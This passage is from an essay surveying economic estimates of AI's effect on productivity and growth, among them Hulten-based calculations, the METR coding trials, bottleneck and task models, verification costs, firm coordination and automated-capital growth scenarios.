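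Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive, so buyers had a reason to use them heavily, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. In their essay, they put generative AI's share of working hours in August 2024 at 0.5% to 3.5%. The survey's figure for that quarter is now 4.1%, above their range, but the objection still holds.

Alexander and colleagues doubt that hours of use are the right measure. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed shopping. Hours also understate the work of AI agents, which can run for a long time after somebody spends a few minutes giving them instructions. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the investment in AI.

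## Estimating growth from the share of tasks AI can do

The hours people spend with AI matter for growth only if they lead to more output. Economists have a quick way of getting from savings on particular tasks to growth in a whole economy, based on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When some tasks become cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly their share of GDP times the percentage saved:

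gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP made up of affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by a quarter. The country can then produce everything it did before with 0.5% fewer resources (2% × 25%) and use the resources it saves to make something else. In a competitive economy, spending on bookkeeping reflects how much it contributes, so we can estimate this gain without working out how bookkeeping interacts with every other activity. By the same theorem, an AI that did all the bookkeeping for free, however impressive, would raise TFP only once, by about 2%.

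### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate for AI is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, he applied Hulten's theorem to the following ten years, using inputs from other people's studies.

One group of researchers had estimated that large language models could substantially speed up tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP. Another group had studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that American firms would save money by using it for only 23% of the tasks it could help with. Two experiments, on customer service and professional writing, gave an average labour saving of 27%. Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, and Acemoglu assumed that AI would not make the rest any cheaper. Multiplying the four numbers gives:

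0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

TFP would therefore be about 0.7% higher after ten years, a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later gains would have to come from harder ones. He estimated that GDP would rise by no more than 0.9%, slightly more than TFP because firms would also invest more.

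The result is small mainly because the first two inputs leave AI with only 4.6% of all tasks. Even if AI did those tasks without any labour, the gain would be only 2.6% over the decade, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Someone who finds Acemoglu's estimate too low therefore has to argue mainly that AI will do a larger share of tasks, rather than that it will do them better.

### The same formula with other inputs

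The French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

The largest change is in exposure, which triples. This input matters most but is also the least certain. Aghion and Bunel took 60% from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require, while Acemoglu's source rated individual tasks. The study they used counted tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP, so they had to assume that the exposed share of tasks is about the same as the exposed share of GDP. A different study of tasks in rich countries gave 18.5%, close to Acemoglu's number.

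Their case for raising the share of profitable uses is stronger. The 23% figure holds only if computing never gets cheaper. If its cost falls 22% a year, a rate they took from a study of computing costs, half of the possible uses would be profitable within ten years. To estimate the saving on each task, they added an experiment on programmers that Acemoglu had left out as too narrow. Using the lowest published value for every input, and then the highest, they got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

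As a check, Aghion and Bunel estimated how much AI would add to annual productivity growth if it matched earlier technologies. A boost like the one from computers in the United States after 1995 would add 0.8 percentage points, and one like the boost from electricity in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points.

Anthropic based its estimate on actual use. In November 2025 it had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI saved about 80% of the time. Researchers then weighted each task by its share of American wages and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They estimated that if the whole economy adopted AI for the observed tasks over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor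 productivity by about 1.1.

Anthropic's arithmetic differs from the other two mainly in using the logarithm of the speedup, so making a task five times as fast counts as a gain of 161% rather than a saving of 80%. The 18% total gain therefore implies that the observed tasks make up about 11% of paid work (0.18 ÷ 1.61).

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic | Source of the difference |
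|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can help with | 19.9% | 60% | About 11% (implied) | Ratings of tasks, ratings of abilities, or observed use |
| Share of that work done with AI after ten years | 23% | 50% | 100% | Constant computing costs, falling costs, or assumed universal adoption |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | About 80%, counted as 161% | Two experiments, three experiments, or Claude's estimates |
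| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | About 60% | Almost none |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 1.1 points | |

Claude's estimates of time are the weak point in Anthropic's figure. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks for which it knew the real times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real times, almost as high as the 0.50 for the programmers' own forecasts, but neither did very well. Claude also sees only the conversation, so if a teacher gets a lesson plan in 11 minutes and then spends an hour correcting it, the estimate leaves out that hour.

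In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted its estimate of the labour productivity gain to allow for tasks that Claude fails at, which cut it from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for chat users and 1.0 for companies that build Claude into their own software. The 1.8 figure counts only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Anthropic disclosed that including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points. It chose the higher cut-off because that reproduced its earlier estimate of 1.8, so the new figure doesn't confirm the earlier one.

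Industry-by-industry estimates fall between Aghion and Bunel's and Anthropic's, or a little below that range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. SUERF's policy brief *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which do a lot of finance and computing work, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan.

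If normal TFP growth is about 1% a year, even Anthropic's estimate would only double it. That would be a large gain by the standards of the last fifty years, but less than the tripling at which the NBER editors begin to call AI transformative.

### What experiments on workers found

Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, based their estimates of savings on experiments with AI that is now several generations old. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) lists the best known of these experiments. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15%, and less skilled staff gained most. Consultants using AI did 40% better than colleagues without it on tasks within its abilities, but worse on a task outside them. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a set task 55.8% faster.

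Then a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found the opposite. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the design. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers overestimated AI's help by 40 percentage points on average, so they thought it was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

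METR (2026) began repeating the trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Together they did more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning group, and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new group.

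METR thinks the real gains were probably larger than it measured, because the people who benefit most from AI had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. People's reluctance to work without AI will become a bigger problem as AI improves, since a trial needs somebody to do so.

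METR has looked for cheaper methods that don't need such a group. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 records of work that seven METR employees did with Claude's coding agent in January 2026. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures compare the time spent with the time the same work would have taken by hand, but people give AI many jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI points out that a similar calculation overstates the gain in productivity for this reason.

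A researcher might, for instance, have AI build an interactive display of data. It would have taken days by hand, so AI saves a lot of time, but the display adds little to the research. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 programmers, researchers, academics and managers about speed and value separately between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

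The sample was not representative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier 40-point error, gave the lowest answers. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

Even so, these answers can be compared with the formula. Multiplying Acemoglu's first three inputs implies that AI saves 1.2% of labour across the whole economy after ten years. For Aghion and Bunel, the figure is 12%. A worker whose output is 1.4 to 2 times as valuable saves the equivalent of 29% to 50% of their labour. That is far more than either estimate, but few occupations are as suited to AI as programming.

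According to the Real-Time Population Survey, AI was saving 2.2% of all American workers' hours by the second quarter of 2026. That is already nearly twice what Acemoglu's inputs imply for 2034. People may well exaggerate their savings, as METR's programmers did, and they may not use the time saved to produce more. But even half the reported figure would be about what Acemoglu's inputs imply for 2034. The survey figure has been rising by about a third of a percentage point a year, compared with 0.12 points in Acemoglu's calculation and 1.2 points in Aghion and Bunel's.

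### Where the premises fail

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. If AI makes a task 10% cheaper, it hardly matters whether economists measure the cost saving as a percentage or a logarithm. If the saving is 80%, using the logarithm doubles the estimated growth. Anthropic's estimate of 1.1 points of TFP growth would be about 0.5 if it had used percentages, as Acemoglu did.

When changes are large, the estimate also depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points assumes an elasticity of one between tasks within each occupation. At 0.5, the tasks that AI can't speed up hold back the rest, and the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. At 1.5, workers can shift towards what AI does best, and the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

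The formula also needs a fixed list of tasks that AI can do, and these lists quickly go out of date. Acemoglu's list comes from a study published in 2023. By January 2026, Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs.

History suggests that this premise matters a lot. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) asked what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given machines any new tasks. They estimate that about 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. An economist in 1950 who applied Hulten's theorem to the tasks machines were already doing would have missed most of the growth to come. The exact percentage is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic".

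The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, such as new drugs, because they are not cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. Acemoglu excluded AI's effect on science because, he wrote, large advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame" (quoted in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, *AI in Science*, 2026). Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think this omission explains most of the difference between his view and that of Charles Jones, who has considered growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment.

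*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online critique, objects that a paper about AI's effects on the whole economy can't dismiss the most important channel, faster scientific discovery, in a sentence. The objection to the paper's scope is fair, but the omission may matter little in a ten-year forecast, since new medicines and batteries take years to test. In a thirty-year forecast, leaving out science would be very hard to defend. Aghion and Bunel, who also leave it out, expect the gains from cheaper tasks to end once firms have adopted AI, whereas faster discovery could raise the growth rate permanently.

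An estimate that leaves out new products can also overstate AI's benefits. Acemoglu points out that some new products, such as tools for manipulating people online, could add to GDP while making people worse off.

The last premise is that AI doesn't improve after researchers measure it. Anthropic says this is unlikely and that its figure is not a forecast. In less than a year, the ten programmers who took part in both METR trials probably went from losing time with AI to saving time.

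### How high the formula can go

Better AI means higher inputs to the formula. With Aghion and Bunel's 60% for exposure, their most optimistic 80% for the share of uses that are profitable, and Anthropic's 80% saving, TFP would be about 22% higher after ten years. That adds roughly 2 points a year and reaches the bottom of the NBER editors' range. Transformative growth is therefore possible without new science, but AI would have to do nearly half of all work at a fifth of the labour cost within a decade.

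This makes the formula a good check on forecasts for the next few years. Anyone who predicts that today's uses of AI will add 3 percentage points a year to growth should be able to name the tasks and savings that would produce that increase.

No choice of inputs can make the formula produce lasting acceleration, though, so a low estimate from it is not evidence against explosive growth. If AI could do every task in the economy without any labour, every input would be 100% except labour's share of costs, which is 57%. The formula would then give a gain of 57% over the decade, or about 4.6% a year, after which growth would return to normal. That answer is absurd, because companies in such an economy could keep expanding by building more machines, and could put those machines to work on research.

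## Bottlenecks when some work still needs people

For years or decades before AI can do every task, companies will use it for some tasks and people for the rest. A task that production requires but nobody has yet automated is a bottleneck, which economists also call a weak link.

How much bottlenecks hold back the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose the price of one task falls by three quarters relative to everything else. If the elasticity is one, firms use about four times as much of it and spend the same share of their budget on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about twice as much, so their spending on it roughly halves. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free recipes still needs a cook to serve dinner.

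### When part of the work becomes free

Consider a clothing company in which design and sewing each account for half of the costs, and the elasticity between them is 0.5. Its output is then:

output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ design work + ½ ÷ sewing)

If the company does 100 units each of design and sewing, its output is 100. Doing twice as much design work raises output to 133, and doing ten times as much raises it to 182. Even unlimited design work would raise it only to 200, because the amount of sewing stays the same.

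The same arithmetic works for a whole economy. If tasks that make up a share s of GDP become free and unlimited, and the other tasks stay as they were, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Jones and Tonetti derive a version for any elasticity σ below one:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s)) to the power of σ ÷ (1 − σ)

The table gives the number by which output is multiplied.

| Share of GDP that becomes free and unlimited | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
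|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all paid labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both cite the middle column. Automating the first 90% of the economy multiplies output by ten, and automating the next 9% multiplies it by ten again, so most of the gain comes near the end. Jones uses the first row to temper excitement about AI that writes code, telling audiences that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer". Someone who expects AI to do nearly all work can accept that figure and cite the much larger gain in the last row.

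The formula underestimates long-run gains, though, because it assumes everyone stays in the job they had. If AI took over half of all tasks, the people who used to do them could move to the other half. If they were as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, those tasks would have twice as many workers, and output would quadruple rather than double. By the same reasoning, the gain for software would be about 4%. Retraining a programmer as a nurse or an electrician takes years, so the table is a better guide to the short run.

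The choice of column matters as much as the choice of row. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. Most published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower because those estimates include the gains from automating more tasks.

They also note that a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

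An elasticity below one also means that losing most of one kind of work sharply reduces output. If the clothing company lost nine tenths of its sewing, its output would fall by 82%, even with all its designers at work. Jones concludes that bottlenecks could delay the benefits of AI and hasten the harm, since somebody who used AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link. AI could therefore cause social upheaval well before it caused an economic boom.

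### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti use a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at that point, so the firm gains only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker improves slowly, if at all. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6% a year faster than people have at theirs.

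This is why stopping automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later TFP growth. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that people spent almost nothing on them, and economic growth would have depended on how fast productivity rose in the tasks people still did. By 2023, machines did an estimated 81% of tasks but accounted for only 42% of income, with the rest going to the people who did the other 19%.

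The 87% figure is uncertain. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1. If the dates ChatGPT gave for each task made automation look twice as fast as it was, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the result would disappear. Their numbers have also changed since a February talk, summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, in which they put automation's share of past growth at around half. They labelled the March version preliminary.

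To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. They run the model twice, with different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business generally, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5% a year faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, so the model no longer describes anything real by that point. In later runs that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reached 13% by 2040.

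The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the economy AI is entering. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect the truth to be a mixture. They were surprised by how long the explosion takes in the fast one, given how strong the feedback is.

The results of both simulations depend on whether people must always do some of the work. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, output doesn't explode in either one. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which the slowest-improving work comes to dominate spending and limits overall growth. In the slow simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything is indistinguishable for 75 years from one that never will.

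The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between ideas and automation in one number. Above one, growth feeds on itself without limit. Below one, growth settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth = feedback × population growth ÷ (1 − feedback)

The estimated feedback is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. If the population grows by 1% a year, a feedback of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes far more than a century to get there. A feedback of 0.90 gives 9%. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero. Nobody can estimate the feedback to within a few hundredths, so the model is a poor guide to growth in the distant future. Its prediction of a slow start is more reliable, because it comes from the many tasks that still need people.

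### Whether the past is a guide

Most of the criticism is about how much of this history applies to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks generically, whereas inventors would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. For example, after the flying shuttle sped up weaving in eighteenth-century Britain, spinners couldn't keep up, and inventors soon produced spinning machines.

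But that incentive has long existed, because hospitals, schools and builders have had good reason to pay well for machines that save labour. Jones and Tonetti's data already include the slow progress there. Directed invention speeds up progress only if AI makes the hard problems solvable. Coey thinks it may, since AI can help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If so, a model fitted to the past forty years or more would understate how quickly new ideas come.

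Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that companies could expand by investing, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. But machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task they are able to do, and companies can already build more of them. Digital workers would change the result only by taking on tasks that machines would otherwise have reached much later. If they could do everything that people do at a computer and nothing else, the gain would be close to that in the second row of the table, which is large but not explosive.

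Coey also suggests that people and AI may do the bottleneck tasks together. A nurse with a good AI assistant might look after more patients, even if nobody would leave the ward to the AI. Productivity in the remaining human work would then grow faster than 0.5% a year, and the bottleneck would ease without anyone automating those tasks. This seems to describe how most people now use AI better than Jones and Tonetti's assumption that either a person or a machine does each task.

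The blog Bayesian Investor goes further in a July 2026 post, whose author expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view the elasticity hardly matters, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy, which companies can expand, unlike the workforce. The author also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns general skills could have had much effect on them.

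The argument holds if the robots arrive. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon rewire a renovated building or help a patient with dementia through a confused night, and the history of self-driving cars supports their doubt. Cars drove themselves across a desert in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. However, that history predates the recent jump in AI's general abilities, which is what Bayesian Investor thinks has changed.

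In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson treats the breadth of AI's abilities as the central dispute. AI has improved fastest at mathematics and coding. If skill in those fields makes it much easier for AI to learn everything else, many bottlenecks could disappear at about the same time. If each field needs its own large effort, they will disappear one by one, as they have since 1950. Hanson doubts that AI has made much progress in most other jobs.

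Even with very capable AI, the limits on research would differ by field. Benjamin Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the non-physical work, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). Chemistry and biology would gain less because people would still have to run the experiments.

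### Checking the work

Even if AI could do most tasks, people might still have to check the results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this checking would become the limit on growth. The cost of getting AI to do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check widens. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can judge all three in seconds.

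The table applies here too. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a person who only checks can get through ten times as much, and no improvement in the AI will raise that limit. People can check less often, though, when AI does several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that AI can sometimes do in an unbroken run. If AI can do only every other step of a ten-step job, people have to take the work back five times, but if it can do all ten, they need to check only at the end. In this model, productivity therefore doesn't rise in proportion to AI quality, and a modest improvement in the AI can raise productivity a lot by joining two runs together.

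Catalini and colleagues warn that trying to get around this limit by having AI check AI creates false confidence, because the systems tend to share blind spots. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, saw a milder version of the problem when he gave projects to Claude, according to EconoTimes. AI critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but he had to judge for himself whether the work as a whole was appealing, too long or repetitive.

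Not all work needs a human check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, and factories test only a sample of their bolts. Firms also rely on contracts and insurance when they can't inspect what they buy, and Catalini and colleagues expect a business to develop in insuring AI's work. Sampling works less well when mistakes are rare, serious and unlike one another, as is roughly the case in hospitals and banks, so checking could remain a bottleneck there for a long time.

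In some areas, firms may not check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues think competition will push companies to skip this step, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. The need for checking would then not limit recorded output. GDP would include the sale of a faulty product this year but miss the damage that shows up later. They call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", in which output soars while people get little of what they wanted.

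Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of people who can check AI's work to shrink. People learn to judge legal or financial work by doing the routine parts early in their careers, and AI takes over those parts first. They think practising with AI could train people faster, so the shortage isn't inevitable, but firms have little reason to pay for training that benefits their competitors.

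### Coordination inside firms

Organisations can be a bottleneck too. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* reports that executives keep telling Mollick the same story. A few teams of two or three people become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, but the company as a whole sees no such boom and instead gets fights over who is responsible for what. These are executives' impressions, but they suggest that a company's output depends on more than how fast its people do their tasks.

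*Organizing Intelligence*, an October 2026 paper by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, models competence (how well a person or an AI does tasks) separately from coordination (how well they work with others). Each has its own threshold, and crossing one has very different effects from crossing the other.

An AI that outperforms every individual worker can still be less productive than a team, because people combine their skills. Imas and colleagues imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Both skills are essential, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so either kind of worker alone has a combined score of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each scores 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat each of these people alone but score below the team. If AI becomes better than everyone at every task, each copy becomes more productive,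 but the best size for an all-AI firm stays at about seven copies.

Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the benefits of dividing up the work. In the example that Imas and colleagues work through:

best size of firm = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.75, typical of the people in the example, the best firm size is six workers. At 0.97, it is about 57. As the score approaches one, the best size grows without limit, and above one, a larger firm always produces more per worker. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm then takes over, though smaller markets can still support firms that employ people.

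Jobs can disappear suddenly even before AI reaches that threshold. In one run of the model, AI becomes more competent within a firm that also employs people, and the firm gradually reduces its specialists to none. In another, AI's coordination improves from 0.80 towards 1.04. At around 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than firms made up of people, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at once. From outside, employment could look stable until shortly before that happens.

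AI is currently well below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only about 40% to 60%. These estimates leave out the time saved by working in parallel, which is a major reason for using many agents. Companies founded around AI also employ about 25% fewer people than similar start-ups, as the model would predict for AI that is good at tasks but poor at teamwork.

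Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios rather than forecasts, and admit that the formula in their example is somewhat ad hoc. The giant firm appears partly because the model lets companies rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price. In reality, a firm trying to expand without limit would soon run short of chips and electricity, and their prices would rise. The model may be more useful for what it implies about measurement. Most benchmarks test one AI on one task, so they could miss an improvement in teamwork that mattered far more to the economy than the gains they measure.

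### What becomes cheap shrinks

The arguments above concern what the economy can supply, while Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, starts from what people want. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that growth comes from solving problems people still have, so a technology stops driving growth once it has solved its problem thoroughly. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%. If AI makes thinking as cheap as light, thinking's share of GDP should shrink in the same way.

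The same elasticity also affects how buyers divide their spending. When something becomes much cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to make up for it, they spend less on it and more on everything else. This is a good reason to doubt that AI companies' revenue will keep growing until it rivals the world economy.

A small share of GDP is a weaker reason to expect a small effect on how people live than to expect a small effect on growth. Electricity's 2% share roughly measures what slightly cheaper electricity would add to output today, not what electricity has already contributed. A country that lost its supply would lose far more than 2% of its GDP. Coyle accepts this, calling such technologies fundamental but unimportant to current growth. The move from candles and gas lamps to electric light took generations, and a similar change within ten years would be a discontinuity whatever AI's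 share of GDP.

Coyle's argument depends on people having something else to buy that AI can't also make cheap. She expects value to shift to human relationships, trust and perhaps things made by hand. Her prediction could hold even if robots become very capable, because some people will want a human nurse or teacher for the human contact. But machines can't increase the attention a nurse can give in an hour, so a country that spent most of its income on such work would record slow growth, even if its factories could make almost anything for almost nothing.

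## If machines could do nearly all work

Korinek divides economic history by what limited output. In farming societies, good harvests let the population grow, but the amount of land was fixed, so land was the limit. Since industrialization, companies have been able to keep building factories, and the limit has been the number of workers. If computers and robots learn to do people's work, companies can add labor by building more machines.

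### When machines make machines

Trammell and Korinek start from an economy like today's, where machines can't easily replace people. In the textbook formula where capital earns a third of income, doubling the machinery with the same workforce and technology raises output by 26%, so each machine produces 37% less. If the country keeps adding machines, it eventually spends all its saving on replacing worn-out ones, and growth stops. Rich countries have avoided this because technology makes each worker about 2% more productive every year, so extra machinery stays useful.

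Partial automation can speed up this kind of growth. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks and get more of them done. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of machines, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year makes output grow by about 2% a year, and automating 9% makes it grow by about 20%. Even then, output depends on the people doing the remaining tasks.

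That dependence ends when machines can do everything production needs, including building more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so the thousandth machine adds as much as the first. Machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people. The elasticity between the two only has to rise above one, so that plentiful machines can make up for scarce workers. From then on, capital alone can sustain growth, at a rate given by:

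growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose a country saves 25% of its output, needs $3 of capital to produce $1 a year, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year (depreciation). Its economy grows by about 3% a year, which is good but unremarkable. If its machines add as much to output in a year as they cost, it grows by 20% a year. The table keeps saving and depreciation the same and varies the price of a machine that adds $100,000 a year to output. That price has to include the machine's share of the factory and power supply.

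| Cost of the machine | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.2 | 0% |
| $300,000 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| $200,000 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| $100,000 | 1 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 2 | 45% |

So even complete automation would not produce explosive growth unless the machines that replaced labour were cheap and long-lasting. If 20% of them wore out each year, growth with the $100,000 machine would be 5% instead of 20%.

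*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses a growth rate of 18% a year for a fully automated economy. This figure comes from a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, 10% of capital wears out each year, and households respond to the high returns by investing 56% of output. If they invested only 25%, growth would be 2.5% a year with the same machines.

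People might well save more in such an economy, since automation would shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income. But Latham-Proença has no credible estimate of output per unit of capital for an economy of robots, data centres, power systems and mines, and nobody else seems to have one.

If the quality of the machines stays constant, growth is fast but steady. If engineers keep making them cheaper or better, output per unit of capital rises and so does the growth rate. A rising growth rate is explosive growth in the strict sense.

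### Epoch AI's simulation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds this mechanism into a simulation of the world economy. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. AI workers raise output, part of which pays for more chips and AI research. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that still need people limit how much automating the others raises output. A hypothetical planner chooses the investment that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time. The model assumes that AI can eventually do every task, given enough computing power.

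When Epoch AI announced the model, it reported growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year while automation was under way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how early growth accelerated. It could pass 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, though reaching 30% a year required automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

They then added three assumptions to the model that would slow growth: AI developers capture little of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive close to full automation.

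Much of the early boom is a quick, one-off gain. With an elasticity of 0.6, automating 30% of tasks can raise output to at most about two and a half times its starting level, even if all displaced workers find other tasks and companies build the factories to match. Over five years, that is growth of 20% a year, but growth would fade if automation stopped there. The growth rate at 30% automation therefore depends as much on how fast automation happens as on how far it goes.

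The model also makes predictions that its makers don't believe. With its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 36 times what the four biggest American spenders planned for 2026. Potlogea and Ho allow that investors may be passing up enormous gains, or that the model may lack something investors can see. They think anyone who is nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen is overconfident.

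The American research organisation RAND produced a more modest estimate by running many simulations with varying inputs. It compared a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can replace them completely. GDP grew faster in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median difference was 2.6 points, because a minority of simulations with very fast growth raised the average. RAND treats these gains as an upper bound because it assumes that developers make such AI safe and deploy it successfully.

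### Research or ordinary work

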